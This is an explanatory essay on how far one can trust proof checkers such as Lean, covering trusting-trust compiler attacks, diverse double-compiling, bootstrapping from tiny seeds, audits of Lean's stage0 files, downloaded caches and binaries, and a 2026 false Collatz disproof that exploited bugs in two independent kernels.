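The Go toolchain is a better example of widely used software that has been checked. *I'm Independently Verifying Go's Reproducible Builds* (Ayer, 2025) explains that the toolchain is written in Go, so building it requires an earlier version of Go. A rebuilder who used one of Google's binaries for this would be vulnerable to a trusting-trust attack by Google, or by anyone who had broken into Google.

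Ayer therefore started from version 1.4.3, which a C compiler can build. That version compiled 1.17.13, which compiled 1.20.14. Ayer ran this sequence with GCC and Clang, another C compiler, on both Debian and Amazon Linux, and got "the exact same bytes every time". The resulting toolchain reproduced Google's published toolchains for versions 1.21 to 1.23. For later versions, Ayer's system uses a published toolchain that it has already verified.

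This follows Wheeler's reasoning, with Google's binaries as the compilers under suspicion and the C compilers as cT, although several versions of Go lie between them. Ayer considers a compiler backdoor "vanishingly unlikely" after this. That seems fair for an attack on Go alone, since GCC and Clang would both have to contain hidden code that recognised Go's source and changed it in the same way. However, GCC and Clang are not wholly unrelated, because Clang's developers originally compiled it with GCC.

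Another gap is that Ayer's system downloads the source from Google, which could in theory send a backdoored version to Ayer alone. Ayer publishes the hashes of the source archives so that others can compare them with their own copies.

### Is the trust only moved?

When Wheeler announced the dissertation on a mailing list, Evron (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, objected that the process is endless, "as you trust the second system" to be free of backdoors. Wheeler agreed that everyone must accept some components in the end, but denied that this was blind faith. Simply switching from cA to cT would only move the trust from one compiler to the other. Diverse double-compiling uses cT to check cA, so an attacker has to corrupt both in matching ways.

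The defender also picks the second compiler, possibly years after the attack, and can repeat the test with others. It can be a very old compiler, a private one that nobody else has seen, or one that has been proved correct but is too slow for everyday work. Attackers usually need only one weak point, but here an attacker who wanted to be safe from detection would have to corrupt every compiler that a tester might choose.

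I think Wheeler has the stronger argument, provided that the second compiler really is different, which it often isn't. Developers of GNU Mes, a small C compiler for building other software from scratch, compiled it on three Linux distributions with three major versions of GCC and got identical binaries. Wheeler welcomed the result but pointed out that all three checks relied on GCC and much of the same supporting software. Different versions of GCC share an ancestor that an attacker could have corrupted long ago. The developers later used tcc as well.

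### Would the attack last?

A hidden rule has to keep matching its target as both the target and the compiler change from year to year. If it stops matching the compiler's source, the next recompilation removes the attack. If it matches the wrong program, somebody may notice. A bug made Thompson's compiler grow, for example, which attracted attention. The attack stopped working once the other group had experimented with the compiler, though they may never have recognised it as an attack.

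Wheeler replies that an attacker could use several independent rules so that some survive, and could return to repair them using access gained through the attack. Programmers who noticed a malfunction might mistake it for an ordinary compiler bug and work around it. This is plausible for a well-funded, persistent attacker, but each visit would risk discovery again. An attack that nobody maintains would probably not survive decades of changes to a compiler like GCC, but it wouldn't need to last that long to affect one release of a proof checker.

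### Shared hardware

Two different compilers may still run on the same kind of processor, and a subverted processor could in theory corrupt both. To reduce this risk, the tester can run the second compiler on a different or much older machine, and that compiler may even produce code for another type of processor. Wheeler also cites a computer that Gabriel Somlo built from a programmable chip, whose manufacturer knows much less than a processor's manufacturer about what the chip will be used for. The computer can run Linux, but its speed in 2020 was about 65 megahertz, a small fraction of an ordinary laptop's.

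Wheeler thinks the test could be extended to chips, but the difficulties are severe. Chips are much harder to compare than files, because the comparison might require an electron microscope and small defects in real chips would cause false alarms. Contracts often forbid chip designers from seeing parts of their own chips' layout. A match would also apply only to the chip that was examined. For now, the objection still stands for anyone who worries about the processor's manufacturer.

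### Attacks on developers' tools

Criminals have attacked compilers and related tools several times. In 2009 researchers discovered Induc, a virus that looked for installations of Delphi, a programming system for Windows, and modified the compiler. Every program then compiled on that machine carried the virus, even though the programmers' source code was clean. Induc carried out only half of Thompson's attack, because it did not spread through a compiler that compiled its own successor. It spread from infected programs to other people's copies of Delphi, so a fresh copy from the manufacturer would have been free of it.

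The XcodeGhost attack of 2015 was simpler still. Attackers persuaded iPhone app developers to install a counterfeit copy of Xcode, Apple's programming toolkit, and the counterfeit added malicious code to every app built with it. The security company FireEye estimated that more than 4,000 apps were affected, including WeChat and Angry Birds 2. The official Xcode was clean, so the malicious code could not spread to Apple's next version. Developers could have detected the counterfeit by comparing it with the official copy.

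Wheeler lists two more cases. In Operation ShadowHammer, which the security company Kaspersky disclosed in 2019, attackers changed one line in the programming tools of at least three games companies, replacing a Microsoft library with a malicious one. Octopus Scanner, malware from 2020, infected projects in the NetBeans programming environment and spread through their builds.

For Induc, XcodeGhost and ShadowHammer, a rebuild with a clean copy of the same tools would have produced a different file from the infected one. For Octopus Scanner, the rebuilder would also have needed a clean copy of the project, because the malware infected the project itself. None of these cases would have required a second, unrelated compiler, which is necessary only when the official copy of the compiler is corrupt and every clean-looking copy descends from it.

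The nearest thing to a real trusting-trust attack outside Bell Labs is a story that the programmer Mike Stute told online. In his account, a former graduate student had altered a university's compiler to insert messages into a program and a backdoor into the login command. The hidden code came back when staff recompiled the compiler from source. The story rests on his recollection alone. The lack of confirmed cases is somewhat reassuring, because the attack is difficult and stolen passwords are much easier to use. But a successful attack would be very hard to discover.

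### A tampered compiler and the pump

The checker for the pump proof would be at risk from a compiler altered to recognise it, but not from one altered to open a way into login programs. A compiler that recognised the checker could produce a kernel binary that accepts one particular false proof and handles every other proof correctly. People who read the kernel's 8,000 lines of source would find nothing wrong, and a proof about that source, like the one in con-leche, would still be valid but would not apply to the binary. If the same compiler had built several of the kernels in Lean's toolchain, it could have altered all of them.

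This would matter far more for a proof of millions of lines than for the pump's two-case argument, which the engineers can check on paper. For the pump, the greater danger is tampering with the compiler that builds the controller's software.

The engineers could run Wheeler's test on the compiler that built the checker. A pass would show that the compiler's binary corresponds to its source, but a modern C++ compiler has millions of lines of source that they will not read. For this one purpose, an easier check is to compile the kernel with two unrelated compilers and run both binaries on the same exported proof. The binaries will differ, but the verdicts should agree, just as both of Wheeler's small programs print 4. This takes one more build and one more run, and the builds need not be reproducible. The check would not expose a bug in the kernel's source, which both binaries would share.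 It is also harder to extend beyond the C++ kernel, because most of the rest of Lean is written in Lean, so building it starts from the output of an earlier Lean.

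## Can a proof checker be built from a starting point small enough to read?

Diverse double-compiling tests an existing compiler. Programmers can also avoid relying on an existing compiler by bootstrapping, which means building a toolchain up from simpler tools, starting with a binary called the seed. If a person can read the whole seed, and only readable source code is added after that, hidden code in an old compiler can't get into the new one. Programmers have built GCC, the standard C compiler on Linux, in roughly this way. Nobody has yet done it for Lean, because Lean's developers write most of it in Lean.

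### From 357 bytes to GCC

Linux distributions traditionally start from ready-made copies of a compiler, a C library, a shell and some basic commands. In Guix these once came to about 250 megabytes, and inspecting them was "next to impossible", according to the Guix manual's chapter *The Full-Source Bootstrap*. In a blog post of the same name, Janneke (2023) announced that a graph of more than 22,000 packages now had a 357-byte program at its root.

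The program, called hex0, reads a text file of hexadecimal digits, skips any comments, and writes the byte that each pair of digits stands for. For example, the pair 58 becomes an instruction that fetches the number of arguments the program received. Hex0's own source is such a file, and running the seed on it produces the seed again, though this alone proves little because a tampered hex0 could also reproduce itself. But any other program that converts digits to bytes should give the same result, and a person could convert the 357 bytes on paper. Guix's developers therefore count the seed as source code.

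Each tool in the chain makes the next one easier to write.

| Tool | What it does |
|---|---|
| hex0 | Turns pairs of digits into bytes |
| hex1, hex2 | Add labels, so that code can refer to a place in the program without anyone counting bytes |
| M0, M1 | Let programmers write short names for instructions instead of digits |
| cc_x86 | Compiles a primitive form of C; its own source is in assembly code |
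| M2-Planet | Compiles a larger subset of C |
| GNU Mes | Combines a Scheme interpreter, about 5,000 lines of simple C, with a C compiler written in Scheme |
| TinyCC | Compiles ordinary C; programmers patched it so that Mes can build it |
| GCC 2.95.3 | Builds the next tools, together with equally old versions of the C library and other GNU programs |
| GCC 4.9.4 | Compiles C++ as well, which modern GCC needs |

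The chain has to pass through old releases of GCC because GCC's developers began to use C++ in its source in 2013, and building it since then has required a C++ compiler. They added support for RISC-V, a newer type of processor, only after that change, so Ekaitz Zarraga had to add it to an older release, GCC 4.6.5.

Only the code at the bottom of the chain is short. GCC has millions of lines, so nobody who runs the chain will read everything that goes into it. The chain still helps, because an attacker could no longer rely on an old binary and would have to hide code in public source, where somebody might find it.

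### What runs underneath the seed

Guix starts from more than the 357 bytes. In 2023 it also used a ready-made copy of Guile, another Scheme interpreter, to run the first builds. This copy was about 25 megabytes and could in principle have altered any file that passed through it. It was still among Guix's packages in February 2026, according to Guix's *IRC channel logs* (2026). Linuxiac's *GNU Guix 1.5 Brings Plasma 6.5, GNOME 46, Rootless Mode, and More* reports that the project is still reducing the amount of prebuilt code. The builds also run on an existing Linux kernel (the core of the operating system, unrelated to a proof checker's kernel) and on a processor that users cannot inspect.

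*Trusting trust*, a blog post by the European defence company Helsing, describes how the company's engineers audited a 256-byte version of hex0, the program from which they build the compilers that Nix uses. Of the 256 bytes, 84 are headers that Linux uses to load the program, and 172 are code. The engineers made 121 checks and found nothing hidden. They also examined the next few tools, up to the small C compiler, and compared each early stage with two other versions of the same program in assembly language. They did find some minor faults. For instance, the early assemblers don't report an error if an input file is missing.

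The audit is useful evidence, although it is a company's account of its own work. Helsing's claim that a self-copying backdoor has "simply nowhere" to hide is too strong. Helsing later concedes that the whole chain runs inside a copy of Nix that its engineers had built with an inherited compiler, on an operating system they had not bootstrapped. Hidden code in either could alter the output of a step. To check Nix, the engineers would have to rebuild it inside the audited environment and compare the result with the copy they started from.

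*live-bootstrap* (Štikonas, Dersey and fosslinux, 2021) tries to remove the operating system as well. It begins with builder-hex0, a minimal operating-system kernel whose source is in the same hexadecimal notation as the seed. This kernel runs the early tools, and larger kernels take over later, ending with Linux. The developers also reject some files that many Guix packages include, such as generated configuration scripts and parsers, because people cannot easily audit them. But somebody still has to prepare the starting disk on an ordinary computer, which the developers call a "currently unsolved problem" in the 2024 version of their instructions.

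In March 2026 a developer explained in Guix's logs that builder-hex0 lets programs access no hardware except the display, so everything must happen in memory until Linux starts. In June another programmer presented shpack, which builds GCC 4.7 from a tiny seed in two and a half minutes, on both Intel-type and ARM processors. Shpack needs a running Linux, and it accepts a few pre-generated files that live-bootstrap would reject. According to one participant in Guix's June logs, only live-bootstrap can work without a running Linux, and only on 32-bit Intel-type processors.

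Another participant suggested that one person bootstrap everything, including the operating system's kernel, and publish the hashes, while others build more quickly on ordinary Linux and compare their results. A match is good evidence that their own Linux did not alter the build, provided that the builds are reproducible and that no attacker has compromised both machines. Shpack also uses different early compilers in place of Mes, so if the Shpack and Mes routes produced the same binary, comparing them would be a form of diverse double-compiling. The processor would still be part of the trusted base.

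### How a build of Lean starts

An engineer with a trustworthy GCC can compile any program written in C or C++. The C++ code of Lean's official kernel therefore poses no special problem, but the parser, the tactics and the compiler are in Lean, so building them takes an earlier Lean. The developers keep one in the repository, in a folder called stage0. It consists mostly of C files that an earlier Lean generated from its own source. Lean's build documentation describes the standard build in three steps:

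1. A C compiler turns the files in stage0 into a working, slightly outdated Lean.
2. This older Lean compiles the current Lean-written source.
3. The build joins the result to the current C++ code, freshly compiled, to make the stage 1 binary.

Stage 1 contains the developers' latest changes to the compiler, but the old compiler produced it. Repeating the process with stage 1 gives stage 2, the first version compiled by the new compiler. Stage 3 should be identical to stage 2, and the developers use it only as a sanity check. A tampered compiler would pass this check, as it would pass the usual self-test for compilers.

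The files in stage0 are text, but a program wrote them and hardly anyone reads them. The documentation treats the folder as a black box, "equivalent to downloading a bootstrapping binary". Live-bootstrap's developers refuse to accept generated files of this kind. If an attacker put self-copying code into stage0, every later version of Lean could inherit it while the source written in Lean remained clean.

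| Part of the Lean binary | Does it pass through stage0? |
|---|---|
| The kernel's C++ code and the C++ part of the runtime | No, a C++ compiler builds them from current source at every stage |
| Short Lean-written functions that the kernel calls, for instance to build expressions | Yes |
| The parser and the elaborator, which turns the user's text into exact statements and proof terms | Yes |
| Tactics | Yes, but the kernel checks the proofs they produce |
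| The compiler | Yes |
| The standard library's compiled files | Yes |

The kernel's independence from stage0 protects it less than the table suggests. All these parts normally run in one process and share memory, so hidden code in the parser could interfere with the kernel. In the release notes for version 4.33.0, Lean's developers (2026) list several kernel bugs that only a malicious program in the same process could exploit, and describe running such a program as "already known to be unsafe". Checking the exported proof in a separate program removes this risk.

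It doesn't remove the risk of a false translation. Suppose hidden code in the elaborator recognised the statement about the pump and passed on c(p) ≤ c(p) in place of c(p) ≤ L. The new statement is trivially true, so the kernel and any other correct checker would accept its proof. To catch this, the engineers would have to read the statement in the exported file, using a program that does not depend on stage0. In the online discussion *Trusted codebase size* (Dvořák, 2025), Floris van Doorn notes that outside checkers for Lean, at 6,000 to 8,000 lines each, already include code that prints statements in readable form. The engineers could use a checker written in another language, such as Rust, though they would then have to trust the Rust compiler.

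Van Doorn also guessed that the official kernel has about 20,000 lines, compared with the usual figure of 8,000. The difference is probably because the boundary between the kernel and the rest of Lean is not sharp. Anyone who wants to read everything a verdict depends on should plan for the larger number.

### Retracing Lean's history

In March 2024, shortly after the discovery of the xz backdoor, Yury Kudryashov asked whether Lean had any protection against a self-copying attack through its stage0 folder. He asked in an online discussion titled *stage0*, which Berman (2021) had opened. Henrik Böving replied that a bot or trusted contributors made nearly all updates to the folder, but that no safeguard would stop a trusted contributor from acting maliciously, as one did in the xz case. Joachim Breitner counted 1,825 updates since the folder's creation in November 2019 and wrote a tool to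 repeat them.

For each update, the tool builds Lean from the previous stage0 and the Lean source of that time, then compares the generated C files with those in the repository. If every update matches, today's stage0 follows from an old one and the published source code, with nothing else added.

At first many of the steps failed, for mundane reasons. Lean's developers often work on a separate branch and then rebase it, replaying their changes on top of a newer version of the main code. The rebase leaves the branch's stage0 files unchanged, but they were generated from the older code, so a rebuild gives something different. Sometimes developers had merged a stage0 update and other changes into a single commit, so no commit contained the exact source used to generate the update. Mario Carneiro admitted to correcting a comment or a typo after generating the files without regenerating them,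 since later changes would require that anyway. In a few cases, a command left in the source made Lean stop reading the file halfway.

Breitner repaired most of the failures by replacing the rebased version with the original branch from GitHub. A few needed manual changes, and a sceptical reader would have to examine each one. In late April 2024, the chain reached back only to that February. By 24 May it reached October 2022, in 191 steps, and on 20 June it reached 25 November 2020, in 1,088 steps.

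The chain stopped there because the command that Breitner's tool uses to regenerate stage0 dates from that month. Going further back would require new scripts for an older build system. Breitner made the automatic job run less often but left it on to test new updates. Nobody had posted a later result in Berman's thread by February 2026, so the last reported starting point is still November 2020, a year after the folder was created.

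Starting from an earlier stage0 matters because the rebuild can detect only hidden code added to the C files after the starting point. Code added after November 2020 would have made the rebuilt files differ from the published ones at that step, whereas every rebuild would have copied code that was already there, and all 1,088 steps would still have matched. The audit therefore removes suspicion only from people who first became able to change stage0 after that date. Breitner was one of them, and when somebody asked whether anyone could trust Breitner's own audit, the answer was that others can copy the tool, delete its results and run everything again. They would also have to read every change to Lean's source since 2020, because the audit doesn't check the source for malicious code.

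An attack from before November 2020 would have had to survive many changes. According to *The State of Lean*, a 2026 conference talk, the developers have since replaced the old compiler. A hidden rule that recognised the old compiler's source would probably have stopped working unless someone updated it, and an update through stage0 would have broken the chain. I think the remaining risk is small, though nobody has measured it.

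A bot now updates Lean's stage0 folder automatically, and the project's checks should block ordinary contributions that change it. Some changes to the language still need to update it partway through a contribution, so administrators can bypass the normal process in those cases. The checks therefore don't protect Lean from a malicious administrator or someone who has stolen an administrator's credentials.

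Retracing every update is also an awkward way to build Lean. Each step takes about 15 minutes, so running 1,088 steps in a row would take more than 11 days. An auditor can run them in parallel because the repository already contains the expected result of each step, but somebody who distrusted all the stored results would have to run the steps in order. In Breitner's example, a Linux distribution that built Lean all the way from C++ would have to compile 1,456 versions in sequence.

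Rebuilding Lean 4 by working forward through its history may not be possible. Lean's documentation traces the generated files back to a time when the compiler was not yet written in Lean, but when Carneiro asked whether the history of Lean 4 contains a working C++ compiler for the language, nobody in the thread answered. Carneiro would prefer a short chain of compilers that ignores the history.

### Provers written in OCaml and Standard ML

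OCaml already has a chain of this kind, which matters for Rocq and HOL Light because they are written in OCaml. Building Rocq requires an OCaml compiler but not an older copy of Rocq. The OCaml compiler is itself written in OCaml, and its source archive includes a prebuilt copy of the compiler in bytecode, which consists of instructions for a simple virtual machine written in C.

Nathanaëlle Courant, Julien Lepiller and Gabriel Scherer replaced this copy with Camlboot, which they described in *Debootstrapping without Archeology* (2022). They wrote a simple compiler in Scheme for a small subset of OCaml, then used that subset to write an interpreter for a much larger part of the language, so they did not have to retrace OCaml's history. The interpreter can run the official compiler's source code, though slowly, and have it compile itself. The result was identical to the bytecode that the OCaml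 developers distribute, so the project also succeeded as a case of diverse double-compiling.

The result applies to OCaml 4.07, released in 2018. Current versions of Rocq need a newer OCaml, so a builder would have to work up from 4.07 through later releases, checking that each can compile the next. This would probably take far fewer steps than Lean's chain. Camlboot also depends on a Scheme implementation and a C compiler. Guix's chain can supply both, but running that chain still requires a prebuilt Guile.

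Unlike Rocq, HOL Light normally loads its source into OCaml's interactive system. Its kernel has only a few hundred lines. Because HOL Light keeps no proof terms, a tampered OCaml compiler could do more damage there than in Rocq, which stores proofs in files that users can check again.

Isabelle's logical core runs on Poly/ML, a compiler for the language Standard ML. The compiler is itself written in Standard ML, with a runtime in C++, and its source archive includes a precompiled copy of the compiler in a portable text format. Nobody appears to have published an equivalent of Camlboot for it. Standard ML has several independent compilers and a formal definition, which ought to help, but Poly/ML's source uses features of its own runtime that other compilers lack.

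| Prover | Ready-made part that a build needs | How far an independent check reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Lean | Generated C files in stage0 | Rebuilt from the stage0 of November 2020 |
| Rocq and HOL Light | The OCaml compiler in bytecode | OCaml 4.07, rebuilt without any existing OCaml compiler |
| Isabelle | The Poly/ML compiler in a text format | No published check |

A Camlboot for Lean would probably be much harder to write. An interpreter can run an OCaml program without working out its types, because they do not affect what the program does. In Lean, the types often determine which function a symbol such as "+" refers to, and much of Lean's source uses notation that other parts of the source define. A Lean version of Camlboot would therefore need its own elaborator, which is one of the most complicated parts of Lean. It could skip the proofs in the source, and it would not need to be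 fast, since it would have to compile Lean only once.

### Ready-made proof files

Most people who use Mathlib download its compiled files from a cache with a single command rather than compile it themselves. When Kevin Buzzard ran the command in May 2025 for the project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, it fetched 6,748 files (Buzzard, 2025, *ImperialCollegeLondon/FLT cache*). Mathlib's build service makes these files. According to a warning quoted in *lake exe cache get* (mars0i, 2024), once contributors send their changes to the Mathlib repository, the service will compile them and the files will become available.

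Users of the cache therefore depend on the build service, its storage and the version of Lean it ran, even if they carefully built their own Lean. Looking up files by hash does not change this. In a design that Morrison proposed in December 2022, recorded in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2022), the user's computer calculates a hash from a file's source text, everything the file imports, the Lean version and the project's settings. The server returns whatever file it has stored under that hash.

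Such a hash identifies only the inputs to a build. It would reveal that a user had requested the wrong version of a file, but not that somebody had replaced the compiled file on the server. A user could detect a replacement by compiling the source independently and comparing the two files. Sutherland similarly compared Mathlib files for the Riemann proof, but that comparison would not have exposed a fault in the official copies.

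Comparing builds became easier in August 2026 with Lean 4.33.0. Lean's build tool, Lake, packs compiled files into archives, and according to the release notes, identical files now produce identical archives, whatever machine or folder they came from. The stated purpose was to save uploads and storage, but it also means that anyone comparing a rebuild with the original no longer sees differences caused only by the packaging. The change does not make the compiled files themselves reproducible.

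Users can also recheck the downloaded proofs with a kernel, which catches a false proof but not a doctored definition. The Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean, wants rechecking to become routine. Its roadmap for September 2026 to February 2027 includes a new command, "lake check", that would export a project and recheck it with a kernel of the user's choice. Another planned option would let users build a project without kernel checks and leave all the checking to "lake check". Users could then treat files from a cache like any other unverified proof.

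### Lean's release binaries

Most users also download Lean itself, using a small program called elan that fetches the version each project requires. According to Lean's *Supported Platforms*, Lean's build service produces these binaries and tests them on the most common systems. It also produces untested binaries for other systems, including ARM computers running Linux, which the document warns may be "silently broken". An engineer who wants to check proofs on a separate ARM machine should therefore test the checker there first.

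Linux distributions often compile programs themselves, which gives users a second build to compare. Lean's developers discourage this. When a contributor to Void Linux asked how to package Lean, in Neukirchen (2023), *Distribution packaging*, Sebastian Ullrich asked distributions to package elan instead, because Lean makes incompatible changes every few weeks and a distribution's single version would not work with most projects. The advice also means that most users get binaries from one source and fewer people have a reason to build Lean independently.

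The security of that source depends on the build service and the accounts that control it. An automatic security scan of Lean's repository, shown on the open-source data site ecosyste.ms, gave a score of zero for token permissions because many of the automated jobs did not set a general limit on what their access tokens may do. This is a weakness in the configuration, not evidence of a break-in, and other GitHub settings may restrict the tokens. It still deserves attention because attackers in several recent supply chain incidents got in through automated release jobs.

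The Lean FRO's roadmap has several items on checking proofs but none on signed or reproducible releases. Such releases would not protect against kernel bugs, which have been the more common problem so far, so the FRO's priorities are understandable. But signing takes little work, and the roadmap's plan to ship several kernels in one distribution makes it more important to know where that distribution came from.

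Breitner's audit suggests that much of the work towards reproducible releases is already done. The tool compared generated C files exactly, and more than a thousand steps matched, so Lean's translation of its own source into C must be largely deterministic. The remaining steps are compiling the C and C++ files and linking the results, which other projects have long known how to make reproducible. The audit did not test these steps, so it cannot confirm that a downloaded Lean binary matches its source.

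In the meantime, an engineer can compile Lean from source with a bootstrapped GCC and check whether that build and the official binary accept the same proofs. Before version 4.33.0, two untampered builds could differ because the kernel stopped checking a deeply nested proof when it ran out of a certain kind of memory, and the limit varied with the platform and the compiler's settings. Lean now uses a fixed limit, so two untampered builds should stop at the same point. This comparison would probably expose hidden code in the official binary or in the compiler that built it, but not hidden code in stage0, which both builds would inherit.

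## Do several independent checkers make up for a bad one?

A second build of Lean may expose tampering, but it repeats every mistake in Lean's source. To catch those mistakes, Lean's developers recommend checking a proof with several kernels written by different programmers, in the hope, as Breitner explains, that a bug in one kernel will be absent from the others. For years this worked well, and people found very few soundness bugs. But in July 2026, two kernels accepted the same false proof.

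### How a second program checks a proof

Lean stores finished proofs in compiled files designed for its own programs. An export tool turns them into plain text that lists everything a theorem depends on: axioms, definitions, earlier theorems and proof terms, down to the definition of a whole number. Each line describes one small item, and later lines refer to earlier ones by number. The file leaves out the tactics used to find the proof, so it contains no code to run.

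A separate kernel reads the file from the top and checks that each definition is well formed and that each proof term has the type its theorem states. Anyone who knows the format and the rules of Lean's logic can write one in any language. The most widely used is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

A valid proof may still be a proof of the wrong theorem, so the comparator adds several steps:

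1. Somebody the user trusts writes a challenge file, which contains the statement with the proof left blank.
2. The tool builds the submitted proof in a sandbox and exports both files.
3. It compares the two versions of the statement, including every definition they rely on. A submission that quietly redefines "prime number" fails here.
4. It lists the axioms behind the proof and rejects any that the user has not allowed. Most users allow Lean's three standard ones.
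5. It runs one or more kernels on the exported proof.

Lean's leaderboard for AI provers makes passing these tests the only requirement besides correctness, so readable or reusable code earns nothing extra.

The third step can involve a lot of text. The Riemann hypothesis takes two lines to state in Lean, but the exported challenge for it and four related theorems was 351 megabytes, because it included all the parts of Mathlib that the statements depend on. Experts had vetted that part of Mathlib, but definitions are not always vetted. Xena describes a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest of them. If one of these definitions is wrong, every kernel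 could accept the proof even though the classification remained unproved.

### The false refutation of Collatz

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof", produced with AI assistance, that had no visible gaps. Lean's official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda both accepted it.

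| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 21 July | Jeremy Chen reports a bug in nanoda, and a fix follows |
| 22 July | Lean 4.32.1 fixes a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol |
| 25 July | Kumar publishes the false disproof |
| 28 July | Kiran Gopinathan reduces it to a short proof of False and reports it; Lean's developers post a fix an hour later and release 4.32.2 |
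| 1 August | De Moura publishes a post-mortem |
| 10 August | Lean 4.33.0 brings further kernel fixes |

"False" is Lean's name for a statement that has no proof unless the logic is contradictory. Every other statement follows from it, so a kernel that accepts a proof of False can be made to accept any statement. The bug Hulin found had the same effect, but according to Lean's developers (2026) only a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit it, so users of the comparator were safe. The Collatz bug was more serious because it survived the export. In the note for version 4.32.2, Lean's developers (2026) warned that an attacker could exploit it even against users of the comparator.

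Lean's kernel and nanoda had unrelated bugs. When a definition nests one data type inside another, Lean's kernel replaces it with a simpler auxiliary definition. This step dropped parameters that the data didn't use, so the kernel never checked them. Nanoda did check them, but it failed to verify a type name in expressions that pick one component out of a record. According to de Moura's post-mortem, the old nanoda accepted the part of the proof that Lean's kernel never inspected.

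Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Breitner suggested that both bugs surfaced in the same month because models strong enough to find them had just become available.

A reproducible build would have reproduced both bugs, because they were in the two kernels' published source. Recording exact versions makes builds repeatable, but it can prolong the problem by keeping an old checker in use. Waiting three days before installing new releases is a sensible precaution against stolen publishing credentials, but here the wait would have ended only about a day before Kumar published. After the incident, the developers set the comparator's public website to run nanoda by default and to follow its updates daily.

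Lean's front end, which turns a user's text into definitions, would have rejected the bad definition, so the disproof used a program to pass it straight to the kernel. Some people suggested restricting the feature of Lean that allowed this, but de Moura called the proposal "misguided". An attacker could also bypass the front end by writing Lean's compiled files directly, so the kernel has to reject bad definitions by itself, whoever supplies them. This is surely right, since the argument for small kernels depends on nothing else having to be correct.

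### Is the second kernel a spare car?

Paulson objects to the second checker as well as to Lean's large kernel. On Machine Logic, two days after the fix, he compared storing proofs for later rechecking to driving everywhere with a spare car on a trailer. In his analogy, the car breaks down and the spare doesn't work either. He also blamed the trailer for the breakdown, because the provers that store proof terms seem to be the ones that need so much in the kernel. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had detected a soundness error that the prover's own kernel had missed.

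That last claim was soon out of date. Daniel Selsam at OpenAI searched Lean's kernel with an AI specialised in cybersecurity and found several more programming mistakes. De Moura reports that nanoda caught all of them. Lean's developers list twelve changes to the kernel in their notes for version 4.33.0, and describe five as fixes for soundness faults and a sixth as a fix for a possible one. Two of the five faults, the Collatz bug and one from Selsam's search, could have got a false proof past a comparator that ran only the official kernel. Running nanoda as well would have stopped a false proof that used the second. But Selsam was looking for faults and nobody had tried to use that bug, so Paulson could still reply that no independent checker had yet caught a false proof that somebody believed.

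Other provers had similar trouble. In March 2026 a search with AI help found seven proofs of False in Rocq. For people whose main concern is soundness, Paulson recommends HOL Light or HOL4, whose kernels are much smaller, and says Isabelle has had more bugs than either. This is reasonable advice for someone starting afresh, but it is less useful to engineers who need Mathlib or have already received a proof in Lean.

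Storing exported proofs also lets engineers recheck them later. If someone finds a kernel bug, an engineer can run the stored proof through the repaired kernel, or through one written after the AI model produced the proof. Isabelle users can rerun their proof scripts, but they need a version of Isabelle that still supports them.

### Accidents and attackers

De Moura concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the false proof needed two different bugs, but that users must keep both kernels up to date. How reassuring this is depends on where the proof came from.

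Suppose that an honest but faulty proof has a 1 in 1,000 chance of slipping past a given kernel. If two kernels fail independently, the chance that it slips past both is 1 in a million. Reliability engineers often allow for shared faults with a factor β, the fraction of failures that affect both systems at once. With p for the chance of failure of each kernel, the chance that both fail is then approximately

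βp + ((1 − β)p)².

With p = 0.001 and β = 0.1, this is about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times worse than independence would give. A third kernel with the same shared faults would hardly improve it. (The numbers are invented, since nobody has measured either quantity for Lean.)

This calculation doesn't apply to a hostile proof, because an attacker can choose the input. The two Collatz bugs were unrelated, yet one proof got past both kernels. An attacker needs one usable bug in each kernel and a way to combine them in a single file. The total effort of finding the bugs is roughly the sum of the effort for each kernel, whereas the probabilities of accidental failure multiply. AI models have also made such bugs much easier to find. Still, the proof has to get past every kernel the defender runs, including any the attacker doesn't know about, so a single kernel without a usable bug stops it.

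### Thirty-six checkers

Lean's Kernel Arena, a public site that tests and times kernels, had 36 entries in early December 2026. Their languages include Rust, C++, Haskell, Java, C#, Fortran, COBOL, x86 assembly, the typesetting language TeX, and Solidity, a language for programs on the Ethereum blockchain. The tests include 97 invalid proofs, which a kernel must reject, and 150 valid ones. Another 30 corner cases have no expected answer. Kernels often disagree on these, but the organisers know of none that matters for soundness.

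A kernel may decline a test if it does not support some feature. The Arena also counts crashes and timeouts as declining, and declined tests do not affect the correctness score. Fifteen entries, including the official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean (a checker written in Lean), rejected all 97 invalid proofs. Another twelve accepted none but declined some. The remaining nine accepted at least one invalid proof, and the worst accepted six.

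The fastest entry checks Mathlib with about one thirty-second of the instructions that the official kernel needs, so routinely running a second or third kernel takes little compute. But the 36 entries are not all independent. Two are copies of other entries in WebAssembly, a format that web browsers can run, and two more are the release and nightly versions of the official kernel. Grouping the entries whose names show they are related leaves about 26 projects, and some of those may also share code or ideas.

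Checkers can also share a bug when part of one is ported from another. Lean4lean's handling of nested data types is a port of the official kernel's, so it had the Collatz bug too. Running both kernels in July would not have protected against that bug.

The tests are shared as well. Anyone can download most of them, and the organisers offer them as an aid to people writing new kernels. This helps improve the kernels, but it makes a perfect score weaker evidence than it appears, because a programmer (or an AI model) can keep correcting a kernel until it passes. After the July incident, for example, the developers added tests based on the Collatz exploit. Those tests should keep the old mistake from coming back in any kernel, but they can't show how the kernels would respond to a trick nobody has thought of yet.

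### Do different programmers make different mistakes?

In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published the best-known experiment on this question. Engineers had proposed making critical software safer by having several teams write the same program separately and taking a majority vote of the programs' outputs, which relied on the programs failing independently. Knight and Leveson gave students at two American universities one specification, for deciding whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students, working separately, wrote 27 programs. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million more inputs.

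Six of the programs never failed, and the rest were right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the inputs, roughly ten times as many as would be expected if they failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. The failures coincided partly because some parts of the problem were harder than others, and different people made mistakes in the same places.

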